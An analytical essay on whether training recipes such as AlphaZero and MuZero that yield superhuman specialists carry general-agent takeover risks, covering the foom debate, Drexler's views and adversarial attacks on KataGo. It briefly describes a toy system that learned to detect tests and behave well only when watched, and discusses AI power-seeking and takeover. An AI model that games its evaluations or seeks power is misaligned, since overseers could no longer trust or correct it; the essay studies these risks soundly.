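# Do AI training methods that produce superhuman specialists carry the risks of general agents?

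## How does a general training recipe differ from a general agent?

AlphaZero is a machine-learning algorithm for playing board games, which DeepMind first described in 2017. It starts from random moves, knowing only the rules of a game, and improves by playing against itself. DeepMind used it to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018), the full account of this work, describes training a separate neural network for each game, so the chess network cannot play Go at all.

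AlphaZero is general as a training method but narrow as a player, and the two senses are easy to confuse. DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), blurred them when it described "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master three games. DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate player for each.

The distinction matters because of the worry that advanced AI systems could take over, meaning that they gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. (People using AI to seize power or cause harm is a separate danger.) The usual argument for this worry is that AI systems may pursue instrumental goals, which are things they seek because they help achieve something else, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. A chess network seems unlikely to seek any of these. The algorithm that produced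 it is harder to dismiss as a risk, because people can run it again on other tasks.

A *training recipe* is a learning algorithm together with its search method and settings, which people can rerun to produce a new system for each new domain. The AlphaZero algorithm is one example. Each run of it produces a *specialist*, a trained system that performs well in one domain and cannot act usefully outside it. A *general agent* is a single system that pursues goals across many domains and can take on new tasks without retraining for each. A *general model*, such as a large language model, has learned from broad data and handles many tasks, but it need not pursue goals. It becomes a general agent when someone sets it to pursue goals by acting.

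### How AlphaZero works

The core of AlphaZero is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in a board position and puts out two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The position is $s$, the network is $f$, and its parameters, which start at random values, are $\theta$. The output $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for each possible move, and the output $v$ estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

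These outputs are quick guesses, and AlphaZero improves on them with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program plays out possible continuations in simulation, 800 times per move during training. Each simulation follows moves through the tree of positions examined so far until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates that new position, and the program averages the value into the record of every move that led there. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, write out the rule that decides which move a simulation follows at each step:

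$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( Q(s_t,a) + U(s_t,a) \big)$$

$$U(s,a) = \frac{P(s,a)\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \cdot C(s), \qquad C(s) = c_{init} + \log\Big(1 + \frac{N(s)+1}{c_{base}}\Big)$$

At step $t$, the simulation is in position $s_t$ and takes the move $a_t$ with the highest total of $Q$ and $U$. $Q(s,a)$ measures how well move $a$ has turned out so far. *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a related game-playing program, defines it as the average value from all simulations that tried the move. $U(s,a)$ is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position. $C(s)$ sets the weight of exploration and depends on $N(s)$ and two constants, $c_{base}$ and $c_{init}$.

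Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Move A has an average value of 0.2, a network probability of 0.5 and 80 visits. Move B has an average value of 0.1, a network probability of 0.3 and 10 visits. With $C(s)$ at about 1.25, A scores roughly 0.28 and B roughly 0.44, so the next simulation tries B. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, so if its average value stays low, the search goes back to A.

After the last simulation, AlphaZero looks at how often the search visited each move from the current position. These shares form a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it has lookahead behind it. During training the program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. This is self-play: the system generates its own data by playing against copies of itself.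 The rules then settle the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1, and the program adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared gap between the actual result and the predicted one. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p}$, where $^\top$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last term penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks in its data, and the constant $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves to imitate, and the cycle repeats without using any human games.

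*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, lists the human knowledge that AlphaZero uses. The program has perfect knowledge of the rules, which it uses to work out the position after each simulated move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The network's inputs and outputs follow the grid of the board. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random noise that keeps the search exploring, and chess and shogi games that run too long count as draws. The list is short, but an exact simulator and an exact score are hard to obtain outside games.

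### What the recipe produced

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | 140 million | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program | won 61% of games |

Older accounts often give different numbers for Go. Yamashita (2019) pointed out in a message to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, that the preprint gave 21 million games in 34 hours, while the supplement to the *Science* paper gives the figures above.

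The training times understate the computation used, because DeepMind generated the self-play games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. On one chip, the chess games would have taken about five years and the Go games nearly 180 years.

The chess and shogi results are more impressive because the opponents were built on decades of human work on those particular games. AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions, about 60,000 a second in chess against Stockfish's 60 million. The Go match is weaker evidence of record strength, because the version of AlphaGo Zero that lost had trained for 700,000 steps, the same as AlphaZero, while DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million. The match does support the claim that making the algorithm general weakened it little. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight times as much data from each position, and AlphaZero beat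 it without doing so.

Silver and colleagues reused the network design and nearly all the settings across games, except the exploration noise and the schedule that controls how fast the network learns. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score), only the network's input and output layers had to differ. Independent training runs also reached similar strength, so the success did not depend on one lucky run.

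The same textbook suggests, however, that the three games may be less different than they seemed. All are two-player contests on a grid, with nothing hidden and a clear result. Success in all three is good evidence of breadth across board games, but much weaker evidence of breadth across everything.

### What MuZero changed

DeepMind's next algorithm partly answered that doubt. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans ahead without being given a game's rules. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MuZero and its predecessor both search, but they get their model of the game from different sources.

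When AlphaZero looks ahead, a simulator supplies the next position, the legal moves and whether the game has ended. MuZero learns a substitute for the simulator, made of three connected functions. The first turns what the program has observed, such as recent screens of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts move probabilities and an expected total score from any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board position. The tree search then runs entirely on these predictions.

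MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen. The model is trained only to predict reward, value and move choice over five imagined steps, so it can leave out any detail that doesn't affect those predictions. MuZero also works for single-player games and for games that award points during play. Because an Atari game can last half an hour, the training target for value is the sum of the rewards from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that.

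MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. But it scored below the human in six of those games, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after long chains of correct moves.

MuZero learns "without the rules" only in a limited sense. In board games, the environment still provides the legal moves for the actual position, though not for positions inside the search. MuZero also needs an environment in which it can play and fail repeatedly. It used about 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed.

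MuZero extended the recipe to cover both board games and video games, with or without an opponent, but each network it produced still played only one game. Each Atari game had its own training run, with 8 chips for learning and 32 for play.

That narrowness is partly a choice. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a single agent that learned 26 Atari games together. Its mean score was higher than that of 26 separately trained networks, though its median was slightly lower. So algorithms of this family can produce broader systems when researchers aim for breadth. But the agent was compared only on games it had trained on, and playing an unfamiliar game without further training would be a much harder test.

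### Drexler on learning and competence

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this distinction more general in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that the standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can't do much yet, and call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, the scientist would still solve hard problems, and people would still call the scientist intelligent.

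In humans, learning and performing tasks nearly always happen together. Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate them, so each released version of a system can be "a fixed, stable software object". Rewards shape the system during training and play no part afterwards. AlphaZero, for example, had finished training before it played its thousand games against Stockfish. It searched afresh at every move but did not learn from the match.

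Drexler concludes that, because competence does not require continual learning, people can have a highly capable system whose behaviour is relatively predictable and constrained. If competence did require it, any capable system would be changeable and therefore potentially unstable.

This seems right, but it is easy to read too much into it. Drexler's table lists learning from experience as "optional" for AI systems, so a developer can leave it switched on. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version and send it out as an update, so a fixed version may not stay in use for long. More importantly, freezing a system stops it from acquiring new skills through training but does not limit how many it already has. A language model whose parameters never change after release can still follow instructions for a task that nobody had in mind when training it.

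Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When learning is separate from competence, he argues, that ability need not sit inside any one system. A development process that keeps producing new specialists could have it even if no specialist did. In the small example of AlphaZero, the ability to learn shogi belonged to the algorithm and the people running it, not to the chess network.

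### Two scales

Most classifications of AI rate only the trained system. The best-known, the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, sorts systems by how well they perform and how general they are. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI with human-like breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme with AlphaZero, Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold all listed as "Superhuman Narrow AI". That grouping is fair for the trained systems, but it doesn't distinguish Stockfish, which people built specifically for chess, from AlphaZero, whose training algorithm also produced a shogi champion in twelve hours.

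In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, distinguished a general training method from a general agent. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, grants that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" but still treats the program as evidence about how general algorithms can be. One can accept both points without accepting the essay's larger conclusions about how fast AI will advance.

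We can measure breadth separately for recipes and trained systems. The breadth of a recipe is the number of domains in which it works with little new human effort for each. The breadth of a trained system is the number of tasks it can do without further training.

| | Breadth of the recipe | Breadth of the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Narrow: people tuned it to chess | Narrow: chess |
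| AlphaZero | Wide across board games | Narrow: one game per network |
| Large language model | Wide: the same training method works on almost any text | Wide: many tasks from one network |
| Human | Wide: a child can learn almost any trade | Wide: an adult handles many tasks and keeps learning |

The human row fits a little awkwardly because people have no equivalent of a released version. The closest human equivalent of a training recipe is the capacity to learn, which is never fully separate from the person who has it.

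Stockfish is also an imperfect example. Maharaj and colleagues note that the neural network it now uses to judge positions came from a design for shogi programs. People can transfer ideas between hand-built systems, but a general training recipe saves them that work.

A wide recipe also doesn't always produce the stronger specialist. Maharaj and colleagues gave a famously difficult chess puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to Leela Chess Zero, a public project modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish found the forced win in about 24 minutes. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding it, and spent 92.5% of them on a single wrong first move. When the researchers supplied the right first move, Leela found the rest after 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed around 500 million. This is only one unusual puzzle, but it shows that Leela, the product of the wide recipe, had a blind spot that the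 hand-built Stockfish did not share.

Of the kinds of system in the table, the language model has changed AI most since 2018. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes "a clear trend towards generalist, flexible AI systems". A language model can score high on both scales without being a general agent, because breadth alone does not give it a goal to pursue.

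AlphaZero remains the clearest case of a general training recipe producing a narrow agent. DeepMind conceded in its 2018 announcement that AI systems with very high skill were "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks". If chess banned castling, for example, the trained network would carry over evaluations learned from games with castling, and some of them would now be wrong. Applying the recipe to the new game would require changing one rule and, going by the original run, training for about nine more hours on the same hardware.

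## Why might the recipe itself be dangerous?

DeepMind chose chess, shogi and Go, but nothing in the algorithm confines its users to harmless games. The argument that a general training recipe is dangerous in itself, whatever its products are like, starts from there. It has four premises:

1. The recipe reaches superhuman skill in well-specified domains, meaning tasks whose permitted actions and measure of success people have defined exactly enough for a computer to run and score attempts.
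2. Some of those domains, alone or together, give great power to whoever masters them.
3. Retraining is cheap enough that someone will choose those domains.
4. The new skill can arrive faster than other people can build defences against it.

If all four are true, the danger need not wait for anyone to build a general agent. A handful of specialists could be enough.

The claim about superhuman skill would be false if the recipe depended on features of games that most useful work lacks. Julian Schrittwieser, AlphaZero's lead engineer, told Scientific American that AlphaZero is "an algorithm trying to solve complex, multistep problems", but the magazine itself described its scope only as many, perhaps most, board games with fixed rules. In Go, nothing is hidden and the result is clear. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the game's other conveniences in a 2017 comment on the MIRI essay about AlphaGo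 Zero: the possible moves are limited and known, nothing is random, and the history of a position hardly matters.

People are also bad at guessing where the limits lie. Another commenter in that discussion doubted that a chess program built this way could keep up with Stockfish on equal hardware, because chess rewards fast search more than subtle judgement. DeepMind published AlphaZero's first chess results within two months. (The commenter then objected, fairly, that AlphaZero had run on much more powerful hardware.)

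The claim about power would be false if mastering a task that a computer can score never brought much power. Power over people usually takes money, allies and time as well as skill. The argument depends on there being tasks, such as breaking into computers or designing dangerous molecules, that a computer can score and that also bring power. Chess doesn't meet both conditions because mastering it gives nobody power, and war doesn't because nobody can fight millions of wars for practice.

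Whether retraining is cheap depends on the cost of hardware and the cost of writing a simulator and a score for the new domain. AlphaZero's practice games were generated on thousands of chips. Yudkowsky suggested in the MIRI essay that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's chips, which others could not freely get, or DeepMind's unusual expertise. The simulator and score take very little work for board games. The premise would be false if that work stayed slow and expensive in other domains, or if the few organisations able to pay for it all declined. But a finished specialist is much cheaper to run than to train. AlphaGo Zero played on four chips, so a thief who copied a trained network would avoid most of the expense.

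The history of Go supports two different accounts of how quickly AI becomes superhuman. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates, from patchy early data, that programs passed human beginners by about 1987, and dates superhuman play to May 2017, which amounts to about thirty years of warning. Yudkowsky emphasised the end of that period, when programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to beating everyone in about two years. Once DeepMind had the right algorithm, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman play in three days.

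The next domain might also take about three days, though someone would first have to build its simulator, which could take years. The premise about speed would also be false if defenders got the same specialists early enough to use them. A program that finds software flaws also helps defenders, but they still have to install every repair, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

### The 2017 exchange

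Yudkowsky wrote the essay as part of an older dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. Starting in 2008, they had debated whether one AI system might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky had in mind a period of weeks or hours, according to the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023). Hanson also expected fast growth, but spread across a whole economy of AI systems and their owners.

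On Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had held that a system's architecture, its basic design, matters less than the knowledge people have accumulated about each field and the special-purpose components that many firms would build and sell to one another. AlphaGo Zero seemed to count against that view. It used one neural network where the previous AlphaGo had used two, and it played better without learning from human games or using any of the knowledge of Go that players had developed over centuries. DeepMind had not needed a market of component suppliers either. Progress had also been fast without any AI system improving itself, which had been the main mechanism in Yudkowsky's original argument for foom.

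Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system where a program can generate its own practice. But he argued that if even general AI had to be slow to build, specific to each field and dependent on a large market, then a program without human-like generality should not have turned out so simple and strong. He expected Hanson to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that people learned over centuries and that machines could not absorb quickly. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thought the world would end if it were false, and he wanted people to watch for evidence against it.

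Hanson replied within days that the question was how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with everyone else's, across tasks about as varied as those in the world economy. He wrote that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat humans at many specific tasks. Sorting algorithms order lists far faster than people can, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions using little more than basic matrix arithmetic. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition to this family but saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need.

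In Hanson's experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. So one capable system built mainly on one simple tool is little evidence of how complex a broad system has to be. To learn that, people should look at broad systems, and the human brain was arguably the only one. Hanson admitted that neither view could easily be proven wrong. In a separate post he invited his opponents to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that AI innovations were larger and more general than others.

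I think Hanson had the better of this on breadth, though "one more tool" undersells what happened.

DeepMind had replaced a complicated system with a simpler one that worked better. If researchers could keep doing that for increasingly broad systems, those systems might not need to be very complex, but a single board game could not establish such a trend.

Hanson's reply also bears on the four premises, though neither writer discussed how. He grants something close to the claim about superhuman skill, since he describes simple tools beating humans at specific tasks in many areas. Yet people have had such tools for decades, and no one has used them to seize the world. That is some evidence against the claim about power, although sorting and regression are much weaker tools than a program that can plan.

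### What later readers made of language models

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, reread the MIRI essay and commented that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. OpenAI had taken a simple, standard design, added a lot of computing power, and beaten many specialised programs without retraining the model for each task. A year later Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

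In *Foom Update*, Hanson (2022) granted that the new models combined simple designs with an impressive range, and that architecture substantially affected performance. But he saw little support for foom, because the best systems were not much better than the second and third best and had done "basically zero" self-improvement. Both observations were about the systems of 2022, and their lack of self-improvement is weak evidence about later systems.

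1a3orn reviewed the original debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had held up. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson's view that accumulated human knowledge matters. Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 authors with work on data, more than it credited with work on architecture. Yudkowsky has claimed that GPT-3 generalised further, and with a simpler design, than even his side of the debate had suggested, but 1a3orn found no clear prediction of this in the debate. 1a3orn concludes that neither man clearly won on the importance of human knowledge.

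Yudkowsky's view of computing power has held up less well. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that researchers put into large training runs doubled roughly every six months. This counts against the idea that just anyone could rerun a frontier recipe, though it wouldn't stop a rich company or a government.

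The recipe for language models produces a general model directly, so it doesn't raise the question of whether specialists are dangerous, as AlphaZero's recipe does. If the language-model recipe is dangerous, that may simply be because people can turn the resulting models into general agents, which is the familiar worry.

### Is the learner already a general intelligence?

A bolder version of the argument is that the general intelligence might be the training method, rather than the trained system where people have been looking for it. The chess player is narrow, but the same method was then used to train a shogi player.

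Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, wrote that AlphaZero's learning algorithm is neither fully narrow nor fully general. It can learn any board game, but it couldn't learn to invent rockets, because nobody can turn that into a board game it can play against itself. Alexander expected researchers to build increasingly general learners, starting with one that could learn only Go, followed by ones that could learn any board game, then video games, then writing and art, then whole careers. The most general learner could do all of this and also navigate the world as an agent with larger goals.

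Each step on this ladder adds more things to learn, but the last also adds goals and action. Alexander thought motivation and attention were the parts most likely to need new ideas rather than steady progress. So a learner could become very broad without ever becoming an agent.

Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, so a broad enough learner would qualify. He adds that a process can build a new capability without changing itself. A person who writes a chess program, for example, does not become better at chess by doing so. Drexler concludes from this that the general ability could be spread over many services for designing, criticising, testing and updating AI systems, and that this collection "is not itself a thing or an agent". So general intelligence, as he defines it, is not necessarily the sort of thing that could want to take over.

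Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out a more demanding picture in a reply to the neuroscientist Blake Richards. Byrnes argued that if an AI system as general as a competent human is asked to predict how proteins fold and doesn't know how, it will download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it will read textbooks and try to invent it. He imagined giving the mathematician John von Neumann thirty years, a computing cluster and the relevant literature, and asking for a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a new kind of factory. The three jobs have little in common, but they take much the same ability to work out a solution and build it. Byrnes would count an AI system as general even if it did everything by training specialists and calling on them.

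AlphaZero's recipe fails this test because nearly all the generality came from people at DeepMind. They noticed that the world lacked a better shogi player, wrote the rules into a simulator, obtained 5,000 chips and decided when the result was good enough.

A simpler objection is that a recipe has no goals and does nothing until someone runs it. It can't deceive anyone and has no reason to resist deletion. Any danger has to come from whoever runs it or from the system it produces. The recipe can still be dangerous, but people can intervene through the choice of domain, the score and access to hardware. This protection weakens if a general agent runs the recipe, since a system like the one Byrnes describes could use it as a tool. It would weaken further if the agent applied the recipe to AI research.

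Some developers also want the finished system to keep learning. David Silver, first author on the AlphaZero papers, now runs Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was valued at $5 billion and aimed to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game players. The Decoder quotes Silver as aiming for an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. In a 2025 paper with the AI researcher Richard Sutton, Silver called for agents that learn from their own experience over months or years, rather than mainly from human data. If this works, it will be good evidence for Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 exchange. It would also make the objection about idle recipes much less reassuring, because the learner would be running all the time and acting in the world.

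### Four outcomes that "danger" can mean

The argument is stronger for some dangers than others, and strongest for a seizure of power by the people who use AI. A small group could train specialists in several useful fields and use them against everyone else. The specialists would need no goals beyond their tasks, because the group would supply the ambition and the plan. All four premises are directly relevant to this case. Drexler is broadly optimistic about specialised services but still lists empowering bad actors among their risks.

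An accident requires even less, since nobody has to want the harm. A developer writes a scoring rule that leaves something out, and the trained system exploits the gap. Alexander mentions a program, from researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of such cases, that learned to recognise when it was being tested. It behaved well during tests and went back to its faulty behaviour otherwise. This was a toy system in a laboratory, so it shows that the fault doesn't require general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a specialist could cause a catastrophe. How bad an accident gets depends mostly on what people have connected the system to.

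In a gradual loss of human influence, firms and governments would hand over one decision after another because the specialist did better each time, until people could no longer understand or reverse much of what was going on. This would not require a seizure of power or a breakdown. Cheap retraining makes it more likely because it lets specialists handle more decisions. The premise about speed matters less here, because the process could take decades and still be hard to stop.

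The argument is weakest for takeover by an AI system. Such a system would have to seek power as an instrumental goal and be able to pursue it well outside its task, and the four premises establish neither condition. The argument that the recipe alone could lead to takeover needs a further premise, that training for one narrow task can produce a system that wants power over people and knows how to get it. Without that premise, the fear is about a general agent that has obtained the recipe.

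## In how many domains can the recipe work?

Aguirre (2025) says in *Keep the Future Human* that "for nearly any discrete well-defined task a person can do", developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to do it better than a human. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building smarter-than-human general AI.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "well-defined" means. If it means that a computer can run and score attempts at the task, the claim is close to true, but it doesn't establish how many such tasks there are. If it only means that people can recognise success when they see it, the claim is much stronger and, at present, false. War is the obvious exception, since the winner is usually clear but nobody can repeat a war for practice.

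### What the training needs

The conditions follow from how AlphaZero learns. Its training uses the result of every game, and a human judge could not score 44 million games, so the scoring has to be automatic.

Each attempt also has to use few resources, and the program has to be able to start again after a failure. This applies even to MuZero, because it needs real games to learn its model.

The rules have to stay stable, because the network learns from games played earlier in training. Those games are only useful if the same moves still lead to the same results. In business and war, a move that worked last time may fail the next time because rivals have studied it and prepared for it.

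Finally, there have to be enough attempts. If $K$ copies run at once for a total time $T$, and each attempt lasts for a time $d$, the number of attempts is

$$N = \frac{K\,T}{d}$$

AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess a second during training. Suppose that a fair test of a business strategy takes one year, and that someone could somehow run 1,000 similar companies at once. Ten years would give 10,000 attempts. Suppose also that the usual strategy succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 51% of the time. The standard error of a measured success rate, meaning its typical error from chance, is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ attempts. After 10,000 attempts it is half a percentage point, so it would take the whole decade to make this one-point improvement barely detectable.

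Real learning algorithms do better than this because they learn from intermediate steps as well as the final result. But they would have to do far better, since AlphaZero had 4,400 times as many attempts at a much simpler task.

| Task | Automatic score | Cheap attempts, easy to restart | Stable rules | Enough attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes: number of steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
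| Plasma control | Yes: distance from the target shape | Only in a simulator | Mostly | Only in a simulator |
| Drone racing | Yes: lap time | Only in a simulator | Mostly, but light and air vary | Only in a simulator |
| Running a company | Partly: profit is slow and noisy | No | No | No |
| Winning a war | Partly: victory may be clear, but its cost is disputed | No | No | No |

### Evidence from outside board games

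Matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers, shows how a problem can become a game. Fawzi and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, adapted AlphaZero into a system called AlphaTensor. A three-dimensional block of numbers $\mathcal{T}$ represents the multiplication, and an algorithm for it is a way of splitting that block into simple pieces:

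$$\mathcal{T} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{v}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{w}^{(r)}$$

Each piece comes from three lists of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$, and the symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the others. Each piece requires one multiplication when the algorithm runs. A move in the game subtracts one piece, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The goal is to finish in as few moves as possible.

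The school method for multiplying two 4×4 grids takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. With no human solutions to imitate, AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, though only in a kind of arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. But DeepMind's researchers had to turn the problem into a game, design a new network and generate artificial practice problems with known answers, which is far more than changing the input and output layers. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had improved on AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 grids in the same arithmetic, from 96 multiplications to 95.

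DreamerV3, a related algorithm, needs less adjustment. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025) tested it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and the building game Minecraft. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment, but it practises inside that model instead of using tree search. It was the first algorithm to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, which takes a long chain of preparatory steps. The researchers helped by awarding a point for each of twelve milestones along the way. These results are very good evidence that one recipe can learn many tasks, but weaker evidence that it can become superhuman at them, because many children can also find diamonds in Minecraft.

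Hidden information used to look like a serious barrier, because AlphaZero's search starts from a position that both players can see. Poker programs got around it with other methods, but Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, took longer to master. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota et al., 2025) describes a program that played twenty games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. With the right method, training cost only a few thousand dollars, although earlier efforts with much larger budgets had fallen short.

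Developers also train language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1-Zero model, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Training raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. This method doesn't use tree search, but it still needs an automatic score and a great many attempts.

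The answer depends on what counts as the same recipe. AlphaZero's exact algorithm has had fairly few successes. The broader method of making many attempts, scoring them automatically and reinforcing what worked has had very many, but people often had to redesign the algorithm for each new kind of task.

### From simulation to reality

Plasma control and drone racing meet the conditions only because researchers built good simulators. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold very hot plasma in place, in the hope of producing power from nuclear fusion. The tokamak DeepMind used in Lausanne runs for up to three seconds and then needs about fifteen minutes to cool down, so 44 million attempts on it would take more than 1,200 years. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) describes a controller that was trained in simulation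 instead and then held the real plasma in several different shapes by adjusting 19 magnetic coils.

Aguirre lists drone racing among the skills in which AI is already superhuman. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes a drone called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, a far smaller margin than AlphaZero's in shogi. The researchers had to correct their simulator with data from real flights. Swift depended on the course looking much as it had in training, and it could not recover from a crash, while human pilots could often keep flying if their drones still worked.

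The gap can be much worse where nobody has a reliable simulator. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool did not learn by trial and error, so it is only an analogy. But a specialist trained that way can also score well in development and then do poorly in use, because it has mastered a test that differs from the job.

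### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A superhuman Go program can have serious weaknesses, even though Go meets every condition in the table. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in games against that copy.

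The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't defend it until it is too late. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time.

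The adversary is otherwise so bad at Go that it loses to amateurs. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can learn and use the trick, and it works against other superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences to see whether developers can fix this bug. The first came from KataGo's own developer, who had added examples of the trick to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network. They then trained new adversaries against each.

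| Defence | Adversary's strategy | Positions searched per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 version | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
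| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

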